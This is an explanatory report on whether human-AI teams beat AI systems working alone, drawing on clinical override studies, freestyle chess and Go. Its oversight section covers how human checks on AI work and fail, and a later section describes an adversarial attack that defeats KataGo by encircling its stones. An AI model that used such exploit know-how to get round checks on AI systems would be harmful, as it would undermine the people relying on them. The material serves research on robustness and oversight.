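# Do Human-AI Teams Outperform Autonomous AI? The Evidence and What It Means for Human Oversight

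## What is being compared: people, AI systems and teams of both

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that produce a single result together, regardless of who makes the final decision. Examples include a radiologist reading scans with a detection program and a programmer directing a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps). Researchers compare these teams with people working alone and with autonomous AI, which carries out a task without human input between the instruction and the result. The comparison can help an organisation decide whether to keep a person involved in a given piece of work, and judge how much protection that person offers when the AI system is wrong.

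In an invented example, a hospital has 100 chest X-rays and wants to know whether each patient has pneumonia. A doctor working alone gets 62 right, and an AI system working alone gets 80 right. When the doctor sees the AI system's answer before deciding, the two together get 74 right. The AI system's answers help the doctor get 12 more cases right, but the team still gets 6 fewer right than the AI system alone.

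*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, uses a separate term for each of these comparisons. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, and synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. If H, A and T are the scores of the human, the AI system and the team, augmentation is T − H and synergy is T − max(H, A). For the hospital, augmentation is 12 and synergy is −6. Usage varies, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* applies "synergy" to gains over people working alone, which this report calls augmentation.

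A study that never tests the AI system alone can rule synergy out but can't demonstrate it. Since max(H, A) is at least as large as H, the team's gain over the person alone is an upper limit on synergy, and if the team does no better than the person, there is none. If a doctor scores 62 and the team scores 74, there is synergy if the AI system alone scores 70, but not if it scores 80. Most of the literature has this limitation. In *AutoAnalysis*, an automated update of their review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effects came with an AI-only arm (a condition in which the AI system works alone). On average, the teams did better than people alone but, in those 171 cases, worse than their better member.

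Organisations that already use human-AI teams know even less, because they see only the team's results, as Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*. To learn how the person or the AI system would have done alone, a hospital or software firm has to repeat the task, which takes expert time or computing power. Under Khosravi and Huo's rule, an organisation keeps the team only if it outperforms both the person alone (T − H) and the AI system alone (T − A) by more than a required margin, which an employer might set above zero to cover the cost of the extra member. They applied the rule, with margins of zero, to two studies in which clinicians judged the same X-rays or skin lesions with and without AI support. In all six settings, the assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the AI system alone. A hospital that had compared them only with unassisted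 clinicians would have kept the team, even though on these scores it failed the rule.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The three scores mean little unless each arm had the same chance to do well, most obviously the same amount of time. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 29 teams of people, free to use any AI tools, worked on 17 data science problems. The teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. The autonomous coding tools had ten minutes per problem, and the best of them would have placed ninth. Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration outperforms either humans or AI alone. But ten days for 17 problems is about fourteen hours each, and nobody knows where the tools would have placed with that much time. The contest also had no arm of people working without AI, so it cannot show whether the teams did better than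 people alone, which is one of the two comparisons that synergy requires.

The amount of computing an AI system uses also affects the comparison. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents, typically with four or five workers, outperformed a single agent on a programming benchmark but used more computing and time. Adding a second member to an AI system can therefore help even when that member is another copy of the AI. A study that compares a person working with an AI system to one run of the AI system alone doesn't show whether the person contributed anything that more computing would not have. Researchers can compare the two by price, since the money spent on an hour of a specialist's time could instead buy a definite amount of computing.

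Comparisons also need to account for differences in access to tools and information. If the doctor can read the patient's history and the AI system receives only the image, the team may outperform the AI alone because of the history. That advantage is real, but it might disappear if the AI system also received the history.

Finally, the comparison depends on the choice of tasks. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, report one of the clearest cases of synergy. On their programming problems, AI systems alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. They designed the problems to produce synergy. They included a problem template only if a baseline AI system solved at most 5% of its test versions and each of a set of leading models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work that would slow down an unaided person. The result shows that tasks with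 synergy exist, but employers can't use it to estimate how common they are, because the selection rule fixed the AI system's low score in advance.

### Can a team do worse than its AI system?

A simple argument implies that the hospital's result should be impossible. The doctor sees the AI system's answer and can always accept it, so the team has every option the AI system has, plus others, and cannot do worse. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* (2023), an essay by Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, made a version of this argument about chess, reasoning that a player with an engine cannot be inferior to the engine because the player could just play the engine's move.

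The argument is sound as a claim about what the team could do. To turn it into a claim about what the team will do, one has to add that the person knows when to accept. It helps to split up the 100 X-rays. Suppose the doctor's and the AI system's separate answers fall out like this:

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 50 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 30 | 8 |

Because the answers are yes or no, the doctor and the AI system disagree in the 42 cases where only one of them is right, the AI system in 30 and the doctor in 12. A doctor who always accepted the AI system's answer would score 80, one who never accepted it would score 62, and one who always picked the right side would score 92. The doctor who scored 74 overrode the AI system 18 times, correcting 6 wrong answers and replacing 12 right ones. In a yes-or-no task, overriding raises the score only if more than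 half of the overrides are right, and a third of this doctor's were.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to split the doctor's lost points into two losses. Its baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI system, which here gives 80. Its benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case, which is 92 if the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement. An ideal decision-maker who had to override exactly 18 times, as the doctor did, would make the 12 good overrides and 6 bad ones, and would score 86. So of the 18 points between the benchmark and the doctor's score, 6 are lost by overriding too often. The other 12 are lost by overriding in the wrong cases, which the paper calls discrimination loss. Telling the doctor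 to trust the AI system more would address only the 6 points lost by overriding too often.

A rule such as following whoever is more confident cannot safely replace this judgement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) covers all fixed rules that turn the members' probabilities into a yes or a no. It assumes that every member is calibrated, meaning that events to which a member gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. It proves that a rule can do worse than even the least accurate member in some situations unless it always follows the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident member therefore both carry this risk.

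A team member's confidence can be well calibrated across all cases but may not be across the cases where the other member disagrees. A doctor who is 95% sure may be right 95% of the time overall, but far less often when the AI system gives the opposite answer. An override changes the team's decision only in those cases of disagreement.

Because this theorem concerns the worst case, it does not imply that mixed rules usually fail. Peng and colleagues describe what would make them work, chiefly data on how both members' answers relate to the truth, from which one can learn which member to follow in which cases. People sometimes seem to have such knowledge already. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review describes an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with AI accuracy of 73% on each. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. On classifying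 birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. The experiment did not test this directly, but both results fit the hypothesis. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Gérard Cachon treats this judgement as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing what an AI system produces.

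If the doctor always accepts the AI system's answers, the team will match the system's score of 80, but the hospital pays for a doctor who changes no answers. The simple argument therefore guarantees only a tie. The team can score higher only if the doctor overrides some of the system's answers, which could also bring the score below 80.

### Human, cyborg and AI periods

Whether overrides are worth the risk depends on how good the AI system is relative to people, which changes over time. Kulveit and Hadshar describe this change in three stages. In a human period, people clearly outperform AI systems, though the systems may start to be a little useful. In a cyborg period, people and AI systems have different strengths, and teams of both beat either alone. In an AI period, AI systems do about as well as teams, and people's contribution is negligible or harmful.

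Each field has its own timetable. In 2023 Kulveit and Hadshar placed high-level organisational decisions in the human period, programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. Some fields might never reach the last stage, they note, and others might skip the middle one. (They also think that cyborg periods could be decisive for the risks from advanced AI, even if they are short.)

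A comment under the essay offers a test that makes the vague boundaries between these periods somewhat sharper. For a project with a budget of $1,000, the best plan in the human period is to spend all of it on human labour. In the cyborg period, the best plan is to spend some on people and some on AI, and this would remain true if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, the best plan is to spend it all on AI, and moving even one dollar to a person makes the result worse. The test gives people, AI and teams equal resources, which many experiments do not. Equal resources also matter when interpreting results from chess, where strong players working with engines stayed competitive for a time. Another comment guesses that by 2023 extra hardware could have replaced whatever the human partner still contributed.

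An experiment does not directly show which stage a field is in, because the scheme concerns what well-organised teams can do, while most experiments measure ordinary participants using whatever procedure the researchers chose. We would expect the hospital's figures of 62, 80 and 74 in an AI period, but also in a cyborg period if the doctor had no training in when to override the AI. Telling the two periods apart takes a second experiment with a better-organised team.

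### Oversight

So far the person's job has been to raise the score, but often it is to oversee the AI system. Oversight means checking what the system does, with the power to correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a different measure from average accuracy.

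Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from the oversight of that task. In their example, the task includes both an AI tool flagging possible bleeding in head scans and a radiologist using the flags to reach a diagnosis. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance. The least demanding aim of oversight is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A harder aim is to detect errors and decide whether to override them, and the hardest is synergy. An overseer may therefore be useful even in a team without synergy.

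Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish people inside a decision process from people outside it by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is part of the process. If the decision goes ahead anyway, but the person could have changed or blocked it, the person is outside the process. Oversight in their sense requires being outside the process, prepared, and actually able to intervene. Someone who must click "approve" before each case can proceed, and does so without looking, is part of the process but not an overseer. One person can hold both positions, like a driver who chooses the destination and also watches the automatic steering. Baum and Laux consider this hazardous because people who run a process tend to lose the distance they need to judge it.

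Lawmakers have further reasons for wanting a person present. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn that adding a person to an automated system creates a new, hybrid system, which can combine the weaknesses of both. They therefore want policymakers to specify what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, including a corrective role (improving accuracy), a resilience role (taking over or shutting the system down in an emergency) and a justificatory role (giving reasons to the people a decision affects). Making someone answerable for a decision does not by itself make the decision safer. Gaube and colleagues caution that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

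The hospital's three scores are directly relevant only to the doctor's corrective role, which is to improve diagnoses. For that role, 74 against 80 is a reason to change the arrangement. The scores come from 100 ordinary X-rays, so they provide almost no evidence of how well the doctor would shut the system down if it started to misread every scan.

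## Chess and Go: what human partners added, and when

Chess has the longest public record of human-AI teams competing against AI systems playing alone. Chess engines, the programs that evaluate positions and pick moves, overtook the best human players around 2000. For some years afterwards, a person working with an engine could still do better than an engine alone.

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each used a PC running a chess engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with engines they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov writes that the engines cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove much, and because no engine played alone, the match can't show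 whether either human-engine team was better than its engine. If Kasparov's explanation is right, the match is an early case of AI assistance narrowing the gap between a stronger person and a weaker one.

### Freestyle tournaments, 2005 to 2008

The eight PAL/CSS freestyle chess tournaments, held online from 2005 to 2008, allowed any combination of people, engines and databases, and some engines played alone. Players call a team a centaur when it includes engines but a person decides the move. Centaurs won all eight tournaments, according to Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), although engines were already stronger than any human player.

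The first event had a surprising winner. Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, entered on two machines and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both went out early. The final was between a grandmaster working with a strong colleague and two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. The amateurs won 2.5–1.5, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) recorded. Their ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, and some of the grandmasters in the event were about 1,000 points above them. (A lead of 400 points means that a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.)

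Kasparov drew the general lesson that weak players with a good process beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process. One four-game final is thin support for that, and the winners could not repeat their win. ChessBase wrote the next year that they had tried again and again, and it called a strong player with an engine the ideal team. A study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022) provides better support. It compared how the same people did in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs, and according to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary, the two sets of results were unrelated. Players did not need to be among the best at chess to be good centaurs, though everyone in the comparison played well enough to enter tournaments.

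The centaurs' eight wins also depended on how much time they had. In the second tournament, in early 2006, each side had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. A programmer named Vigi Varkey, who let the engine Rybka play without intervening, won the main stage with 7.5 points out of 8. Most of the 30 titled players failed to reach the final, which a centaur using Hydra won. For the third event, the organisers raised the limit to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to relieve the time pressure on centaurs, according to ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006). The later results therefore partly reflect a rule change meant to help centaurs.

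A similar split between stages occurred at the sixth event, in 2007. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the main stage. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that it came sixth in the final, behind a team led by Rybka's programmer. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in these events, later attributed the difference to preparation. Everyone played everyone in the finals, so teams knew whom they would face and could prepare, whereas in the main stage they learned their pairings at short notice.

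### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because their engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different continuations, and when one found something promising, they compared it across engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position. They also tried to look past the engines' horizon, the point where a program stops calculating.

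Much of their advantage came from preparation. In the third game of the final, Stephen chose an opening he had tested in hundreds of games on the server. His sixteenth move, which he had found in a correspondence game months earlier, gave the opponent difficult problems. At that point the amateurs had more time than at the start, while the grandmaster had used several minutes. On move 23 they rejected nearly every engine's first choice for a queen move that they thought would force their opponent's queen onto a worse square, and they went on to win.

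So Kasparov's "better process" included a good deal of chess knowledge that ratings don't measure well. The engines playing alone also benefited from human preparation, since their operators gave them opening books (stored lists of moves to play at the start). The human in a centaur team could also prepare for a particular opponent and make decisions during the game.

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists several of those decisions, such as how long to think, which lines to analyse more deeply, and which move to play when engines rate two as equal. But people also take time to operate the engines, and they sometimes misread an evaluation or enter the wrong move. An engine playing alone calculates throughout its opponent's thinking time.

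One of Nickel's examples is a clear case of over-reliance. The centaur Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and Günes trusted them and simplified into an even ending. Günes's opponent, who was using a different engine, Komodo, had seen while waiting that the check was strong. In later tests, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the winning idea, and Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a slight preference for it. Günes would have gained half a point by comparing more engines or leaving the right one running.

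### Judging the moves instead of the results

Tournament results depend on pairings and luck, so in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* the computer scientist Kenneth Regan assessed the moves themselves. He compared 850 performances from freestyle tournaments with 849 from engine-only events, all from 2005 to 2008 and each covering at least 100 moves. He ranked them by how often the moves played matched those preferred by Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine. Freestyle entrants held 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have held about half of these places.

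He also measured average error, meaning how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, by Stockfish's own evaluation. On this measure, freestyle entrants took slightly fewer than half the top places. Both results can be true because a team can play Stockfish's move more often than an engine does but lose more on its other moves. In an invented example, a team that plays Stockfish's move 70% of the time and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on each other move has an average error of 0.030 pawns a move. An engine that plays it 60% of the time and loses 0.07 on the others has an average error of 0.028. Thinking time may also have contributed, because the best error scores came from a series of engine matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds a move.

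Evaluating moves with a later engine has its own problems, because Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. If a team looked further ahead and found a better move, the analysis could count it as an error. Regan argues that a quick analysis is still sensitive to the overall quality of play, which is plausible for averages over hundreds of moves but less so for small differences between strong entrants.

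Matching an engine's moves measures resemblance to that engine as well as quality of play. Regan's 2010 version of the study compared moves with those of Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, so they could have scored well simply because their engines were related to it. Stockfish 4 was a better choice, since only an ancestor of it existed when the tournaments took place. But a team that consults several engines and plays the move they agree on will probably match any other strong engine more often, even when that move is no better than the alternative. The freestyle group also covers whole tournaments, including entrants like Varkey who let an engine play by itself. Regan's figures are good evidence that freestyle play was at least comparable to the best engine play of its time, but weaker evidence that the people were the reason.

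### A simulation of the choice between partners

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulation to isolate one of the centaur's jobs, choosing between a human move and a machine move. The human-like partner was Maia, a program trained only on human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong club player. The machine-like partner was Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a third program, the manager, chose between their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, and its score was its average points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

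They compared three kinds of manager. The expert manager, a strong version of Stockfish, chose whichever of the two moves it rated higher. The trained manager saw the position but not the moves, and had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to follow in which positions. The third manager approximated perfect selection by playing out both moves against a copy of the actual opponent and choosing the one that led to the better result. The scores below are for partners of roughly equal strength.

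| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team with an expert manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with near-perfect selection | 0.80 |

Every managed team showed synergy. Choosing between the partners at random did not produce synergy, so the gain came from how the manager chose and not from variety alone.

The expert manager scored surprisingly low. At its strongest setting it would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but it never got much above 0.50 when choosing between Maia's and Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest this is because it rated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. A move that wins only with precise follow-up is a poor choice for a team that will probably get the follow-up wrong. The trained manager had learned how these particular partners did from each kind of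 position, and this helped more than greater skill at chess. This fits the amateurs' success in 2005 and their emphasis on knowing their engines.

What the trained manager learned would be hard to turn into advice for a person. In 1982, Kopec and Bratko found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, especially with pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns in features such as the number of pieces, the pawn structure and the freedom of the king, but each feature explained very little. A simple weighted sum of these features always chose the same partner. The trained manager learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack. The researchers think a human centaur who knew nothing about chess would probably fail.

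They then kept Maia the same and made Leela stronger in three steps, with a stronger opponent each time. At the first step, both the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy, but less than before. At the next two steps neither did, and the team would have done at least as well by leaving every move to Leela. Near-perfect selection still beat Leela alone by a wide margin, even in the most unequal team. It rarely chose Maia's move, but the few times it did mattered a great deal. This suggests that as an AI system gets stronger, a weaker partner may still be able to contribute, but too rarely for an expert or a trained selector to reliably recognize when.

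The margin overstates what a real team could gain, because near-perfect selection relied on knowing how the opponent would reply. The experiment also had no human participants. Maia played without calculating ahead, whereas freestyle players could investigate a position for several minutes and tell their engines where to look. Still, the experiment offers a reason to expect that centaurs would lose their advantage as engines improved, and later tournaments are consistent with that.

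### How long the advantage lasted

The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess in a book as a model for work in the future. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he wrote that around 2008 the best human-engine teams were better than engines alone in games of ninety minutes, but that this might no longer be true in 2013 or 2014. People had added nothing in very fast games for some time, but they still seemed to help in correspondence chess, which allows about a day for each move.

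Nickel's 2014 tournament gives the best direct comparison from those years. Thirty invited players had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines running alone and led 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. If the two sides were equally strong, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, more often than the engines did. Correcting for that lowers their share of the points from about 56% to 54%.

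Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concludes that their advantage came mostly from the opening and nearly disappeared when they gained no edge there. Their lead also depended on which engine they faced. A private engine on powerful hardware tied the centaurs over 30 games, with four wins each and 22 draws, which suggests that more computing could replace a good part of what the human partner contributed.

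Three years later the gap had closed. During a 2017 freestyle event, a participant known as Ozymandias compiled performance tables and posted them on a forum in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds, an engine called Zor had 11.5 points and the best centaurs had 11. About nine games in ten were draws. The figures were interim and had been adjusted by hand to discount disconnections and mouse slips. Half a point over 20 games is no real difference, but the tables do show that human partners no longer gave centaurs a visible lead.

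By then, forecasts about centaurs had split. Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a team with the right operator would beat the best machines, as he told Cowen in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*. The next year, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade", and would have been shorter if companies had kept investing in computer chess after Deep Blue (quoted in avturchin, *Gwern about centaurs*, 2018). A decade is about right if one counts only the years with good evidence that teams beat engines, though the period from the 1998 match to the narrow lead of 2014 was somewhat longer.

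Even choosing between engines no longer needs a person. Cowen's 2024 Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of its chess program, each with a different playing strategy. When one approach fails, the system switches to another, and it plays better than the original program alone.

### Correspondence chess and the disappearing win

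Human contributions should last longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, is not optimistic about the human contribution. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he writes that he took the title with only two more wins than losses, and that one win came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

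Edwards gives examples of what he used to add. In one game, his opponent followed a published opening analysis whose recommended move won a pawn but led to an ending that White could not win. Engines of the time scored the extra pawn highly, but Edwards had found a different rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for them to evaluate. In a 2017 game he used another prepared idea, which he calls "human inspired and computer confirmed". But he says everything changed when engines began using neural networks. In the championship final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn by one square. The next step of his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed a draw under the rules, so he had to try something else. The game was drawn after 119 moves.

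Since then, wins have nearly vanished. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel put the share of draws in many tournaments at around 98%. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. By 23 August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

These draws have two possible explanations. People may no longer add anything, so that each game is in effect one engine playing another. Or both sides may now play so well that neither makes a losing mistake, in which case one player could still be making better decisions without affecting the result. An unbroken run of draws fits both explanations, and correspondence events have no AI-only entrants that could distinguish between them, because a person is always in charge and every entrant may use engines.

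The rise in draws gives some support to the second explanation. In Nickel's 2014 event, 67% of games were draws, and people may still have had an edge. By 2017 the share had risen to about 90%, which left less room for any edge to affect the results. But this doesn't show that an edge survived. The 2014 results against the private engine suggest that it was already small when the opponent had enough computing power, and Edwards expects only that people might exploit small advantages in blocked positions. Someone deciding whether to pay for a human partner can treat the two explanations alike, because a partner whose better decisions never change a result adds nothing to the score.

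Correspondence players could still be tested against an engine running without human help. If the games started from positions in which one side is already under pressure, small differences in skill would turn some draws into wins. Another approach is to change the scoring. Nickel announced a tournament, starting in November 2025, to try a system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar that awards more points to the side with extra material in a drawn game. This might reveal differences between players that ordinary scoring does not show, though players could also earn those points by holding on to pieces in ways that have little to do with good chess.

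### The Go exploit

In Go, people could help for an even shorter period, which Gwern put at a year at best. DeepMind's AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol in 2016 through a serious misjudgement that a top player might have caught. A year later, its successors were so far ahead of human players that Gwern considered a human partner a liability.

Yet in 2023 a person repeatedly beat a superhuman Go program without computer help during the games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned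 the method and won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo.

The second program beats KataGo but is otherwise bad at Go, and people beat it easily. KataGo, however, beats nearly all people. Shoresh and Loewenstein note that this breaks the usual assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. A program that is strong on average may therefore still make errors that a much weaker player could spot.

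Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that it still worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training the program on hand-built positions, training it over repeated rounds against new attackers, and switching to a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated every version, mostly with variations on the same encirclement.

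Pelrine played against the AI system, not alongside it, so these games don't show that a human-AI team would beat KataGo in a normal match. They do show that a person and an AI system can make complementary errors even when the system is far stronger overall. A person watching KataGo's games could learn to notice an encircled ring. That person would almost never have reason to step in against ordinary opponents, so a trial of 100 normal games would probably find no benefit. But the same person could save most of the games against an opponent who knew the trick. People also needed a program to discover the weakness before they could watch for it.

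### What games leave out

One reply to Gwern's comment was that nobody should generalise to all human work from games with limited options and complete information. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had done so when the lesson was hopeful. That answer is fair, and the same caution applies to pessimistic lessons. Chess shows that a real human contribution can disappear within a decade or two, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how long this will take in medicine or software.

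Complete information is probably the most important difference. Both players and their engines have access to the whole board, so a human partner can never know a relevant fact that the engine lacks. Kasparov contrasts this with poker, where players hide their cards. In other work, a person may well have information that the AI system lacks. For example, a doctor can read a patient's history when the system receives only the image.

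Games also produce clear results quickly. Engines can play millions of games against themselves and learn from the results, and Cramton and Stephen could practise against engines until they knew when to overrule one. Many workplaces get such results late or not at all, which slows the training of AI systems and gives people less chance to learn when to trust them. The rules of chess define winning, but in most other work someone has to decide what counts as success, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts.

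## Why a team can beat both its members, and why it often does not

A team can beat its AI system only if the person is right in some cases where the system is wrong and the team can tell which cases those are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital's doctor gets 62 of 100 X-rays right alone, and works first with a weak AI system and later with a strong one.

| | Weak AI system | Strong AI system |
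|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 59 |
| Only the AI system right | 15 | 26 |
| Only the doctor right | 12 | 3 |
| Neither right | 23 | 12 |
| **Doctor alone** | 62 | 62 |
| **AI system alone** | 65 | 85 |
| **Perfect selection** | 77 | 88 |

Perfect selection is the score a team would reach if it chose the right answer whenever either member had it. With the weak system, that score is 50 + 15 + 12 = 77, 12 more than the system alone. The doctor and the system disagree in 27 cases, and the system is right in 15 of them. The team therefore beats the system only if it settles more than 15 of the 27 (56%) correctly. Tossing a coin would settle about half correctly and give an average score of 63.5, slightly worse than the system's 65.

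With the strong system, perfect selection gives 88 correct answers, only 3 more than the system alone. To beat the system, the team must settle more than 26 of the 29 disagreements (90%) correctly. The doctor reads X-rays as well as before, but the system is now wrong in only 3 of these disagreements, and the doctor could wrongly overrule it in the other 26.

The same arithmetic works for any pair, provided the team keeps any answer its members agree on and otherwise picks one of their two answers. Let a be the share of cases in which only the AI system is right, and h the share in which only the person is. A team that always picks the right answer when either member has it beats the AI system by h and the person by a, so the most a team can gain over its better member is the smaller of the two, min(a, h). To gain anything, it must settle more than max(a, h) / (a + h) of the disagreements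 correctly.

A person and an AI system make complementary errors when each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong. The correction rate measures one side of this, the share of the AI system's errors on which the person's own judgement is right. The doctor's correction rate is 12 out of 35 (34%) with the weak system and 3 out of 15 (20%) with the strong one. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 62% in both cases, which is the doctor's overall accuracy. Some X-rays are hard for everyone, so a lower rate is more realistic. Even a perfect correction rate can't add more to accuracy than the system's error rate, which is one percentage point for an AI system that is right 99% of the time.

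### Overrides in seven clinical studies

A break-even point of 90% looks more attainable if the doctor accepts the AI system's answer by default. With the strong system, three good overrides and two bad ones would bring the team from 85 to 86. The doctor would still have to find the three errors among 29 disagreements with at most two false alarms. A calibrated doctor could avoid false alarms by overriding only when certain, which is the exception in the theorem by Peng and colleagues.

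*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the earlier condition for yes-or-no tasks in which the team keeps any answer its members agree on. When the AI system is the more accurate member, the team achieves synergy if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. When the person is more accurate, the same condition applies to the cases where the person switches to the system's answer.

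They then checked seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. In five of them, researchers simulated the AI's answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts Campagner and colleagues report.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Break-even point | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 55% |
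| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 49% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 56% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 86% |
| Colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 58% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 69% |

The teams beat both their members in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI system, and in none of the four where the AI system was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system can discourage people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians in those four studies corrected it too often. The clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and more than half of those overrides were wrong. Wrong overrides were roughly six to eleven times as common as cases in which a clinician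 dropped a right answer for the system's wrong one. Perhaps this happened because the clinicians had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the system's answer.

### Where complementary errors come from

People and AI systems can make different errors because they use different information or process the same information differently. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and several image-recognition programs classify the same 4,800 images, with varying amounts of added noise. On some images, all six people who judged them were confident and right, while at most one of five programs was right. On others, the reverse was true. The correlation between a person's and a program's confidence was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs.

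A person and a program therefore made a better pair, in many conditions, than two people or two programs. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, which is different from beating the better single member. It addresses the objection that a second AI system could have done the person's job. But a statistical formula combined the answers, and how far it relied on each member was estimated from images with known labels. The study shows that the errors differed enough to be useful, but it does not show that a person looking at a program's answer could have used those differences.

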